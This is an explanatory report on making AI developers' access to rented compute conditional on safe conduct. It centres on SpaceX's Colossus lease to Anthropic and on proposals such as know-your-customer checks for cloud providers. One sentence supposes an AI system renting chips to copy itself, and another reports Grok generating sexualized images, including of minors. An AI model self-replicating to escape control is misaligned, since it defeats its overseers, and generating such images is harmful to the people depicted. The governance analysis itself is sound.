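# Supplying computing power to AI developers on condition of safe conduct, and taking it back after misuse

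## What does it mean to supply computing power on conditions?

AI developers, the companies that train AI models or run them for users, need very large amounts of computing power, or "compute". Most of them rent much of it from compute providers, which are companies or public bodies that give others access to large numbers of specialized chips. A provider can attach safety terms to the rental, such as requiring the developer to test its models for dangerous abilities or guard them against theft. Conditional provision means supplying compute only while the developer meets such terms. Revocation, or "reclaiming" the compute, means reducing or ending the developer's access if it breaks them.

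### Chips, data centers and models

Developers make a model by training a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units. Software shows the network billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the strength of the connections between units when the network gets something wrong. These strengths are numbers called the model weights. When training ends, the file of weights is more or less the model, and anyone who has the file and enough chips can run it. The arithmetic suits chips that do many small calculations at once, so developers use graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally made for computer graphics, or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first stage of training alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips for weeks or months.

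Inference is running a finished model to answer requests. It needs far fewer chips per copy than training, but a popular service runs many copies at once. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and the other half to serve about a billion users. A provider that takes chips away from training delays a future model, while one that takes them from inference causes a disruption that users of the current model notice.

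The chips sit in data centers, which are industrial buildings with large power supplies and cooling systems. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest AI site in November 2026, the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, could draw about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

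*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons for AI developers to rent computing power rather than build their own infrastructure. The infrastructure costs a great deal up front, and a company that runs a very large number of chips spends less to run each one. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. By Epoch AI's median estimates, at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s (an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit) and Anthropic about 1.2 million.

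By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. All of them except Meta are major cloud companies that rent out part of their compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's compute came mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic's from Google and Amazon.

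Google DeepMind and Meta's AI labs, by contrast, presumably draw mostly on chips that their parent companies own, though Epoch AI notes that even Meta has signed deals to rent. When a company supplies its own computing power, there is no outside party to enforce a rental condition. For this reason, Heim and colleagues would also apply legal duties to companies that supply compute to themselves.

### Why compute gives a supplier leverage

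In principle a safety condition could attach to anything a developer needs, including its data or its staff. The case for choosing compute comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a long paper by researchers from universities, policy institutes and OpenAI. They argue that large-scale compute is detectable, excludable (its holder can keep others from using it), quantifiable, and the product of a concentrated supply chain. They rate the other ingredients of AI, and the trained model that comes out at the end, on the same four properties:

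| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These are the researchers' judgments and not measurements, but the reasons behind them are fairly concrete.

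Computing power is detectable because large clusters of chips take up so much space and electricity. A 20,000-chip cluster that Sastry and colleagues use as an example needed a little over 25 megawatts, about a fortieth of what New Carlisle can draw now. Epoch AI finds such sites through satellite images, permits and company disclosures, and sometimes infers their power from the visible cooling equipment. It reports that about 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But an observer who finds a data center still doesn't know what is running inside it. An owner could also put one underground or inside another industrial plant, and training would be harder to detect if developers learned to spread it across many small sites. A provider knows where its own chips are, so detectability matters mostly to governments, and to a provider that wants to know whether a customer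 has obtained chips elsewhere.

A provider can take computing power back because it is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by disconnecting it. While one customer is using a chip's capacity, nobody else can use it. Ideas are much harder to restrict. Anyone can copy a published paper at almost no cost, and the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm. Export controls on chips can also fail. Epoch AI cites a quite uncertain estimate that smugglers moved more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips into China in 2024 despite American controls. Renting out chips avoids much of this problem because the customer gets remote access and the chip stays in the provider's building.

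Compute is also easy to count. An inspector can tally chips, and each type has a known speed, so a provider can estimate how many operations a customer's job has used. Lawmakers have used such counts to set thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26. Talent has no comparable unit, and citation counts, which are about the best measure available, are a poor one.

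It is less clear how well the count indicates danger. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that these thresholds cover training but not inference. In its example, a capability that needs 10^26 training operations in one model may need only 10^24 in another that compensates when it runs, by reasoning for longer or sampling many answers. A condition that applies only above a training threshold would miss the second model. Sastry and colleagues themselves treat training compute as a high-level proxy for what a model can do, and expect better measurements of capability to allow better-targeted rules.

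The supply of computing power is concentrated in a few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only ASML builds. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-center GPUs when Sastry and colleagues wrote, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated cloud rental outside China. A rule that binds these few firms therefore affects nearly everyone downstream. This concentration also worries critics, who object that licenses for large-scale compute could raise barriers to competition and centralize power, or let the biggest companies capture their regulator.

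Concentration gives a provider acting alone less leverage than these figures suggest, because its customer needs only one other willing supplier with spare chips. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says Anthropic has deliberately spread its compute across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others. Providers have the most leverage when the large ones impose the same condition, or when a government imposes it on all of them.

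### Where a condition applies

The earliest point at which a condition can apply is before a developer gets any compute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* sets out a scheme in which a developer would notify its government or a designated international body before training a highly capable model. The compute provider would verify that notice before granting access to large-scale compute. At first, the rule would cover only large training runs, to spare smaller organizations.

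Other conditions apply during use. One example from Heim and colleagues is checking whether a customer has reported a training run that passed a legal reporting threshold. A provider could do this because it already meters its machines for billing. More detailed conditions, such as running a particular safety test, are harder to check because the provider cannot do so today without seeing the customer's code and data.

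A condition can also affect the price of computing power or how long a developer waits for it. For example, a provider could offer a lower price or earlier delivery to a developer that had passed an outside safety audit. Earlier delivery was valuable in 2024, when, according to Sastry and colleagues, even companies with multibillion-dollar budgets had to wait months or years for large orders of compute. Such conditions are the mildest form, because a developer that declines the audit still gets its chips, later or at the full price.

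A supplier can also revoke compute that a developer already has. In May 2026, Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX may "reclaim the compute" it leases to Anthropic in its Colossus 1 data center if Anthropic's AI takes actions that harm humanity (Fortune, 2026).

### Who sets it

A private provider can write a condition into a contract without waiting for a law. Musk did something similar when he offered compute to AI companies "taking the right steps" to make their AI good for humanity, in a post reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog. Providers can adopt such terms quickly, but they can also drop them easily, and outsiders may never see the wording.

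A government acting as regulator can bind every provider under its jurisdiction. The US export controls of October 2022, for example, prohibited sales of the chips most relevant to AI to Chinese organizations, though these controls depend on who the buyer is and hardly at all on how carefully it behaves. A rule about conduct would probably need the providers' help. Under anti-money-laundering law, the state writes the rule, and banks identify their customers, keep records and block illicit payments. Heim and colleagues want compute providers to play a similar role, with duties of security, record keeping, verification and enforcement. So one body often sets a condition and a different one carries it out, and a provider that cuts off a customer may be following a government's orders.

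Governments also own or fund compute. Sastry and colleagues list public programs for AI in the United States (the National AI Research Resource), Britain (the AI Research Resource) and the EU (EuroHPC) as of early 2024. The American and British programs aimed to narrow the gap between big technology companies and everybody else, especially academics. A government that supplies compute can make safety terms a condition of access without needing any power over private firms. But those terms reach only the developers that want to use its compute, and private industry held most AI compute at the time.

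An international body could receive the notices in the UN board's scheme, or keep a register of licensed developers. The argument for such a body is that a developer facing strict terms in one country can rent computing power in another. For this reason, Heim and colleagues say their proposal depends on many countries adopting it. An international body would presumably have no chips of its own to withhold, so it would need member states to make their providers comply.

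### Refusing compute and taking it back

Refusing a developer new compute takes only a decision. The developer loses time and perhaps a planned model, but nobody yet depends on the chips it did not get. Withdrawing compute from a running service affects people who had no part in the breach. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) sets out what a developer would have to prepare before withdrawing one of its own released models. According to the paper, customers in safety-critical work need a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human operators. Service contracts may promise a minimum uptime and refunds when the developer misses it. Without exceptions for emergencies, those promises create pressure to put a dangerous model back into service. These preparations assume that the developer knows its customers and chooses when to withdraw the model. A compute provider cutting off the supply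 would usually know much less about who was relying on the model.

Cutting off computing power may also fail to stop the model. A developer with several suppliers can move its work to another supplier that has room. Copies of the weights may already be in other data centers, or on strangers' machines if the developer published them or someone stole them. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running a single copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips. They conclude that nobody could reliably find every copy in use and that oversight has to begin while a model is still in development. A cutoff also can't undo harm that has already spread beyond the system. If a user has obtained the design of a dangerous pathogen from a model and circulated it widely, *Deployment Corrections* considers containment of that incident to have failed, although restricting access may still prevent the next one.

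## What did SpaceX promise, and what did it reserve, when it leased Colossus to Anthropic?

Colossus 1 is a data center in Memphis that dates from 2024, when Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, needed it to train its chatbot, Grok. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired xAI in early 2026 and so became a competitor of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Relations between Musk and Anthropic were poor. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that in February, after Anthropic announced a valuation of $380 billion, Musk called it "misanthropic" on his social network, X. On May 6 Anthropic announced that it was leasing all of Colossus 1.

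The commercial reasons for the lease were fairly plain. Anthropic had more demand than its chips could serve, and Grok had too little demand to fill Colossus. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, cites estimates by Antoine Chkaiban, an analyst at New Street Research, that Grok was earning less than $1 billion a year while Anthropic was on track for more than $40 billion. SpaceX was also about to go public, and a famous customer made its new compute rental business more credible to investors.

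*Musk once called Anthropic 'evil'* (Hajdari) quotes Anthropic's statement that the deal covered more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips, available within the month. *Anthropic and SpaceX*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), points out that the announcement did not state the lease's price, its length or how it could be ended.

### Musk's posts

Musk added his own terms in posts on X, which *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) reproduces. He wrote that he had spent much of the previous week with senior Anthropic staff, learning what they do to make Claude good for humanity, and "was impressed". After that he was "ok leasing Colossus 1", since SpaceX had already moved its own training to the larger Colossus 2.

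Shortly afterwards he made a more general offer. He wrote that SpaceX launches competitors' satellites "with fair terms and pricing" and would supply compute in the same way to AI companies "taking the right steps" to make their AI good for humanity. But he added that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" from any company whose AI "engages in actions that harm humanity".

SpaceX's offer depends on whether a company takes the right steps, such as how it tests and guards its models, but its right to reclaim the computing power depends on whether the company's AI harms humanity. A developer could therefore take every sensible precaution and still lose its chips because its model did serious damage, without having broken any promise. The reservation also wouldn't let SpaceX take chips from a careless developer whose models happened to do no harm.

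Musk's account of his meetings is the only public evidence of how SpaceX applied the conduct test. He set out no criteria in his posts and mentioned no outside audit, but he said that nobody at Anthropic had set off his "evil detector".

The harm condition did not appear in the press release, and neither Roytburg nor Hajdari could confirm in May that it appeared in the contract. One party can't normally add a term to a signed contract by announcing it. If the agreements contain no harm clause, the post gives SpaceX no new rights and only shows how Musk might use SpaceX's existing ones.

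### What the filings show

SpaceX disclosed some of the terms on May 20 in its prospectus, or S-1, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June while SpaceX brought the capacity online. Two weeks earlier, Chkaiban had estimated $3 billion to $4 billion, but only for Colossus 1, and the agreements now also covered part of Colossus 2. Either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice, according to the first version of the S-1, as quoted by Willison (2026). Engadget's *The SpaceX IPO plans are now public* called that provision somewhat unusual.

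On May 28 Musk described a much weaker commitment. "This is a 180 day lease with 90 day notice mutual cancellation thereafter," he wrote in a post quoted in TechCrunch's *How long is Anthropic’s lease with SpaceX?* (2026). He said SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. According to the fuller quotation in The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, SpaceX would provide "a reasonable off-ramp" but might need the chips back "if compute gets super tight". In another post, quoted in Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*, he said the companies might renew at a lower, equal or higher price, so SpaceX could presumably also use its right to cancel to seek a higher price.

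Taken literally, Musk's description means 180 days followed by another 90, or about nine months. The minimum is shorter in SpaceX's amended prospectus of June 3, the *S-1/A*. Neither side could give notice during the first three months, and after that either could leave on 90 days' notice. Together these periods come to about 180 days, so Musk's 180 days probably included the notice period. Campbell, in *Elon Musk's Very Loud IPO Quiet Period*, also writes that SpaceX was guaranteed 180 days of revenue and should have put this in the prospectus from the start.

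On those terms, Anthropic could be sure of its chips only until about early November 2026. SpaceX's assured income from the lease was less than $7.5 billion, the price of six months at the full rate.

None of the published descriptions mentions the harm condition. The paragraph on Anthropic in SpaceX's amended prospectus covers the number of chips (about 325,000 by then), the fee, the exit, and Anthropic's ownership of its models and data, but not safety or conduct. SpaceX gives a commercial reason for the flexible structure: it can earn money from part of its capacity "while still permitting reallocation of that capacity for our own internal initiatives". The passages that Cape Fear Advisors quotes from Anthropic's prospectus, published on October 26, describe the exit in similar terms and do not mention harm either.

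A prospectus only summarizes contracts, so the contracts themselves may still contain such a clause. Outsiders can't check, because SpaceX has not filed them. The SEC's staff asked about this on May 29. SpaceX replied that it had signed the agreements in the ordinary course of business, and that a company must file such contracts only in certain cases, such as when its business is "substantially dependent" on them. It argued that its business was not, partly because it could easily find other customers for the chips and partly because either side could end the agreements on 90 days' notice, the same term that lets SpaceX take its chips back without giving a reason.

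### Three totals for one lease

News reports have valued the deal at nearly $45 billion, $84.5 billion and $120.5 billion. The figures differ because the two companies kept enlarging the deal.

| Document | Most Anthropic would pay | Monthly payment | When either side can give 90 days' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's prospectus, May 2026 | About $45 billion | $1.25 billion | No initial period mentioned |
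| SpaceX's amended prospectus, June 2026 | About $45 billion | $1.25 billion | After three months |
| Anthropic's confidential prospectus, as Reuters reported it in September 2026 | $84.5 billion | Not reported | "Largely cancelable"; no date reported |
| Anthropic's public prospectus, October 2026 | $120.5 billion | About $3.1 billion at full capacity | From January 2027 and March 2027, under separate agreements |

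The total in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) is roughly $1.25 billion a month for 36 months, less the discount for the first two. The $84.5 billion figure, which covers spending through 2029, comes from a Reuters story that KSL published as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Anthropic later disclosed that it had signed and amended several agreements with SpaceX between May and October, so this figure probably reflects the agreements as they stood partway through that period.

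The October figure is also a maximum. Anthropic expects SpaceX to deliver all the capacity in December 2026, and the 30 months from then to May 2029 would cost $93 billion at the full rate. Even with the earlier months included, Cape Fear Advisors finds that payments up to May 2029 would fall between $5.8 billion and $18.75 billion short of $120.5 billion. Either the new terms run past May 2029, or the "up to" figure includes money that Anthropic may never spend. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) likewise calls the total a spending ceiling.

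The firm commitment is much smaller. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, calculates that the earliest exit is in early April 2027 under one agreement and at the end of May under the other. How the $3.1 billion a month is split between the agreements is not public, but four to six months at that rate, counting from December, would total $12 billion to $19 billion.

The later notice dates matter more for a safety condition than the totals. In May SpaceX wanted to be able to leave quickly, but by October it had agreed to stay until the following spring, by which time, according to Bloomberg, Anthropic was its largest customer.

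### Leaving with and without a reason

Either company can use the 90-day exit to end the lease for any reason or none. SpaceX seems to offer this exit routinely. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports the same terms, 90 days' notice after three months, in SpaceX's lease to the AI developer Reflection.

Termination for cause requires the other side to have broken a stated term, and several other deals involving Anthropic or SpaceX include examples. Anthropic cannot cancel its $31.4 billion commitment to Microsoft unless Microsoft commits an "uncured material breach", a serious failure that it has not fixed. Anthropic's equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom end early only if one side defaults. Under SpaceX's option to buy Cursor, a maker of coding software, Cursor could end the agreement over a material breach by SpaceX, but only after giving SpaceX notice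 and a chance to fix it. SpaceX would then owe Cursor $10 billion in fees, the same amount it would owe if it walked away.

A condition for ending a contract can be more exact than "material breach". Under a deal that SpaceX signed in June, Google could leave if SpaceX had not given it access to the promised Nvidia chips by September 30, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). Both companies can check whether SpaceX met that deadline, so they have little to argue about.

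Musk's harm condition, by contrast, sets no threshold. Some of Claude's many users will presumably use it for fraud or hacking, and it is unclear whether one serious crime, or a thousand small ones, would count as harm to humanity. It is also unclear whether an AI "engages in" an action when a person uses it as a tool, or only when it acts against its user's wishes. The wording doesn't limit the condition to copies of Claude that run on SpaceX's chips, so Anthropic could apparently lose access to Colossus because of an incident on Amazon's machines.

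Musk also didn't say in his posts how sure SpaceX would have to be. A news report might be enough, or SpaceX might need to show that Claude had actually caused the damage. As Hajdari points out, the judgment could rest with Musk alone. The parties to a contract can also disagree about a material-breach clause, but a court or arbitrator can settle what it means, and the party at fault usually gets time to fix the problem. Musk's posts don't offer Anthropic time to withdraw a faulty model or block an abusive customer, or anyone to appeal to if it thinks SpaceX has the facts wrong.

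These gaps may hardly matter to SpaceX, because it can end the agreements without proving anything. A harm clause would mainly let it act faster, and how much faster depends on the date. Under the June terms, SpaceX could have given notice on any day from August 2026, and a harm clause would have saved it 90 days. The October terms make the clause more valuable. If Claude did something terrible in December 2026, SpaceX could not give notice until January under one agreement and March under the other, so Anthropic would keep some of the chips until the end of May. With a clause that allowed immediate action, SpaceX could have them back within days.

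SpaceX runs the buildings and could physically disconnect the machines at any time, but the contract determines what it would then owe Anthropic. If SpaceX cut off the supply during the non-cancelable period and the contract had no harm clause, SpaceX would probably be the one in breach.

Ninety days is far too slow to stop an attack in progress, yet it gives the customer little time to replace hundreds of thousands of chips. Cape Fear Advisors notes that SpaceX's right to leave begins before Anthropic receives the capacity it has ordered to replace Colossus. Losing Colossus would hurt Anthropic badly but would not shut it down, because it has other suppliers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic has committed at least $389.9 billion in total to Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX.

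SpaceX's right to leave without cause also weakens the harm condition as an incentive for safe conduct. Good conduct removes at most one of SpaceX's reasons to leave, so Anthropic could keep Claude entirely harmless and still lose the chips because SpaceX wanted them for Grok. If proven harm were the only ground for leaving early, good conduct would guarantee Anthropic its supply, giving it a commercial reason to spend more on safety.

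### A responsible supplier or a rival as judge

The case for the condition rests on the supplier's own responsibility. A company that rents out 325,000 chips knows that it is powering a very capable AI. If that AI were doing grave harm, most people would want the company to stop, and would think it a poor excuse that the lease had five months to run. Musk did at least ask Anthropic about its safety work before he agreed to the lease. Vague wording also has some advantages, because a precise clause would leave out any harm from a new model that its drafters had not foreseen.

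These are good reasons for somebody to hold such a power, but they are weaker reasons for SpaceX to hold it, because SpaceX sells a competing model. A finding that Claude had harmed humanity would damage a rival and free chips that SpaceX could use for Grok. Roytburg describes the clause, if SpaceX can enforce it, as a powerful leash on one of the three leading AI labs. Willison assumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm, and calls the arrangement a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic. Musk is SpaceX's chief executive and chairman, and according to the amended prospectus he would hold about 82% of the votes after the stock sale, so hardly anyone inside the company could overrule him.

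The two companies also seem to disagree about what counts as harm. Hajdari reports that Anthropic refused to remove Claude's safeguards for use in autonomous weapons, and that Musk signed defense contracts with the Pentagon on terms Anthropic had turned down. Anthropic might think that arming such weapons harms humanity, while Musk might think that refusing to is more dangerous. Musk's condition applies to the AI of SpaceX's customers but not to Grok, which in early 2026 generated at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days, as well as images of minors. Regulators in Europe, Asia and the United States opened investigations.

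The analysts who spoke to Roytburg worried more about Musk than about the wording. Andrew Moore, a former head of AI at Google Cloud, remembered Musk as one of the loudest in calling AI a threat to human existence, but Musk now predicts a world of abundance. Moore expected the deal to make both sides a little uneasy, and thought Anthropic would have contingency plans for three, six and twelve months ahead. Gene Munster, of the investment firm Deepwater Asset Management, gave the deal an 80% chance of surviving two years. He had doubts because Musk has a history of changing his mind, and he thought the person in charge of the provision mattered more than the provision itself.

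A written standard and an outside judge would address much of that worry, because Anthropic would depend less on one man's opinion of it. Chkaiban focused more on the money, and doubted that Musk would want billions of dollars' worth of chips "sitting idle". The deal's growth since May fits his view, but it is weak evidence about the harm condition, because SpaceX had strong commercial reasons to keep the customer whatever Musk thought of Claude's conduct.

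## What schemes would make compute depend on safety?

Going by Musk's posts, SpaceX would write the condition, judge whether a customer had broken it and take the chips back. Most published proposals divide these jobs between a government, which writes the rule, and the compute provider, which checks that customers follow it. The provider already knows its customers and meters their use.

### Checks borrowed from banking

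Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require compute providers to check the identity of customers who use very large amounts of compute, as banks already must do with their customers. A provider could see from its billing records when a customer was nearing the threshold and run the checks before the customer reached it. Egan and Heim suggested an initial threshold equal to the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, which only a handful of models would have reached.

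The provider would establish who runs the customer's company, who owns at least a quarter of it, what the compute is for, and whether the customer plans to sublet any. It would check the answers against government registries. It would have to report some customers to the government, such as those on a US trade blacklist, those with unclear funding, or those asking for far more compute than the leading models need. The government could then forbid the provider to supply them. Egan and Heim also mention that an AI system trying to rent chips to copy itself would have to prove that it was a legal entity.

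None of this makes compute depend on safety, because a well-known company with respectable owners can still be careless. Egan and Heim would add a safety condition later. In 2023, seven American AI companies made voluntary safety promises to the White House. If the government made those promises compulsory, a provider could ask a developer to confirm that it was complying before giving it access.

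Reporting rules for banks have had mixed results. US regulators did not enforce them between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, but customers also became more evasive. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so customers split large sums into smaller ones. This practice, called structuring, is now a crime. An AI developer could do the same by splitting a training run among several compute providers. Egan and Heim want providers to share information to catch this, but antitrust law may limit what competitors can tell each other.

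### Four roles for a provider

A year later, Heim, Egan and colleagues set out a fuller scheme in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They give the provider four roles and compare it to an airline, which must keep a security plan, record and identify its passengers, and sometimes refuse to let one board.

As a securer, the provider protects the building, the machines and the network, so that nobody steals a model's weights or shuts down a service that many people rely on. Heim and colleagues think the larger providers' defenses can stop opportunistic thieves if the customer also does its part, but not skilled, persistent and well-funded attackers. They suggest that governments could set security standards by law, as they already do for data centers that handle health or defense data.

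As a record keeper, the provider stores information about who used how much compute and when. The detailed records would normally stay with the provider unless an investigator had legal authority to see them. After an accident, they could help investigators identify who trained the model that caused it.

Verification takes more effort. The provider compares what a customer has declared with data from the provider's own machines. Heim and colleagues think spot checks may be enough for less risky work, much as tax authorities audit only some returns, while riskier work may need continuous monitoring.

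The provider acts as an enforcer when it limits or ends a customer's access. Heim and colleagues want to keep this role separate from verification, because the provider may have to act on police intelligence that it could not have found itself. A regulator may also prefer to deal with a breach in a way that lets the customer keep using the chips.

### How one request would go

Heim and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a law that makes developers notify the government before training a model above a compute threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations, and a developer asks to rent 50,000 H100 chips for 90 days. Each chip can do roughly 10^15 operations a second, so the order comes to about 3.9 × 10^26 operations at full speed. Chips rarely run at full speed during training, and at the 34% that Heim and colleagues assume, the total is about 1.3 × 10^26. The provider therefore knows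 before supplying any compute that this customer could exceed the threshold.

If the developer plans to train one large model, the provider withholds the chips until the developer proves that it has notified the government. Under a stricter law, the developer would need the government's approval. If it plans to train several smaller models, each below the threshold, it doesn't have to notify the government, but it must declare this plan to the provider.

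Once the work starts, the provider compares the declared plan with the actual use, which it can estimate from billing and technical data without reading the customer's code. If all 50,000 chips have been running a single job for ten weeks, the claim about smaller models is probably false. The provider asks for an explanation, as a bank does about an odd transfer, and can limit the job while it waits. If the answer doesn't fit the data, the provider reports the developer to the regulator.

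The provider then has a range of sanctions. The mildest are to slow the customer's access or hold certain jobs until they are approved. The provider can also stop the job that caused concern, reduce the customer's total number of chips, or impose a fine. The harshest sanction is to deny the customer all compute and report the customer to the authorities. A developer that filed a form late would presumably get a milder sanction and keep its other services running. In his posts, by contrast, Musk mentions only reclaiming the compute.

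Heim and colleagues leave it to future rules to settle which breach should lead to which sanction, and how to divide authority between the provider and the government. They also call for "a process for appeal and corrective action", but only in a single phrase. Somebody would have to decide who hears the appeal and whether the chips keep running in the meantime. Stopping them during a two-month appeal would make a developer lose that training time even if it wins, while leaving them on may give a developer that is in the wrong time to finish its model.

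Requiring a notice is also a fairly weak safety condition, since even a reckless developer can send one. But the same procedure would work with stronger conditions. Heim and colleagues mention developer licenses, risk assessments before training and before release, and tests to a set standard. They also suggest that providers might pause a customer's work if its released models were "actively causing harm". This is close to Musk's condition, except that a public authority would back it.

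### Attempts to make it law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, took the first steps by requiring developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, how they were protecting the weights, and the results of their safety tests. A separate rule required anyone who owned or was building a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, with fast enough connections between its machines, to report its existence and location. A cluster of that speed would need about 100,000 H100s, and would take around 12 days at full speed, or five weeks at a realistic speed, to reach the training threshold.

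The order also told providers to report foreign customers who trained models of that size. To carry this out, the Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 that would have required American providers and foreign resellers of their services to run customer identification programs. The rule covered every foreign customer, however small, and critics said it would invade privacy, lose American providers business, and do little to stop hackers. Heim and colleagues proposed checking far fewer customers, but including American ones.

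These measures gave the government information but very little power to withhold compute. According to Heim and colleagues, it could make a provider cut off foreign customers, or a whole jurisdiction, only where there was a pattern of malicious hacking. It had no explicit authority to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that might be misused later, and its enforcement powers did not cover American developers. This was partly because one of the two laws behind the order lets the government demand information from companies, and the other applies only to dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. Making access to domestic compute depend on safety would probably have required a new act of Congress.

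President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that the order still showed that reporting by cloud providers could work, although nobody had tested how accurate the reports would be if a customer tried to cheat. This seems to overstate what the order showed, because the customer identification rule was still a proposal when the order ended.

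California came closer to a law with real force. In August 2024 its legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that applied to clusters of about the same size as the federal order did. When a customer rented enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity and business purpose, and assess whether the customer meant to train such a model. The operator would also have needed to be able to promptly shut down all the resources the customer was using to train or run its models. The bill did not say when an operator had to do this, but a court or anyone else who needed compute cut off quickly would at least have known that it was possible.

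Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, when a smaller model could be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. As signed, it puts no duty on cluster operators.

At the federal level, voluntary promises have replaced the order. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a four-point plan built on independent audits and internal controls. Görgen (2026), in the critical commentary *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, points out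 that the companies' own boards would handle the audits and that no public authority would receive reports or impose sanctions. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which own a large part of the world's AI compute, did not sign. Compute providers could still write the accord's public promises into their contracts, but a developer that breaks a promise does not lose any compute under the accord itself.

### Rules about how developers use their compute

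Some newer proposals would let developers keep their chips but regulate how they use them. These proposals respond to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to "pace" AI research done by AI systems. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written a week after the letter, suggests that companies might have to use at least 70% of their compute for serving outside customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for making more capable models. Requiring companies to use 100% for customers would amount to a pause.

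The hard part is telling safety research from research that makes models more capable, since a lot of work does both. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the code and results from the safety share. A company that secretly used that share to make its models more capable would fund the work and then have to give the results to its competitors. Auditors with as much access as a senior employee would check that the company published what it should and that the "outside customers" were real. The minimum safety share would start at about 5%, low enough to do little damage if companies wasted it.

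Even 5% may be hard to measure at present. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites an estimate from Anthropic that about 6% of research compute went to safety, and notes that the estimate relied on best-effort labels for a single week. The White House accord sets aside no compute for safety research.

These rules would depend on the government and its auditors, with no special role for the provider. Unlike a harm clause, they would not let a hostile government punish a company it disliked, because limits on compute shares apply to every leading company equally, as the AI Futures Project points out. But they are crude, because a careful company gets the same 5% as a careless one. The group would ultimately prefer a limit on risk, under which outside assessors estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe and the government orders it to stay below, for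 example, 1% a month. That would reward caution directly, but it relies on judgments that companies will lobby over and a government could abuse.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed a more conditional version in August 2026. The government would first work out which kinds of automated research are dangerous and at what level. Only companies that passed that level would face incentives to move compute and staff toward safety work or toward wider use of existing models. The institute argues for preparing now, even though the size of the risk is uncertain, because the possible harms are serious and a political backlash against AI could otherwise lead to a blunt measure such as a ban on new data centers.

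### International limits

A national rule covers only the compute a country can control, so other proposals would limit training worldwide. The following three would bar all developers from the largest training runs.

| Proposal | Training that would be banned | Training that would need safeguards or approval | Who could withhold compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty for a global compute cap | Above 10^24 operations | 10^21 to 10^24 | Each national government |
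| "Pause button" (2025) | Above a limit still to be chosen | Not specified | Governments that license, make or export chips; providers; the chips themselves |
| Agreement to prevent premature superintelligence (2025) | Above 10^24 operations | 10^22 to 10^24 | A coalition led by the US and China |

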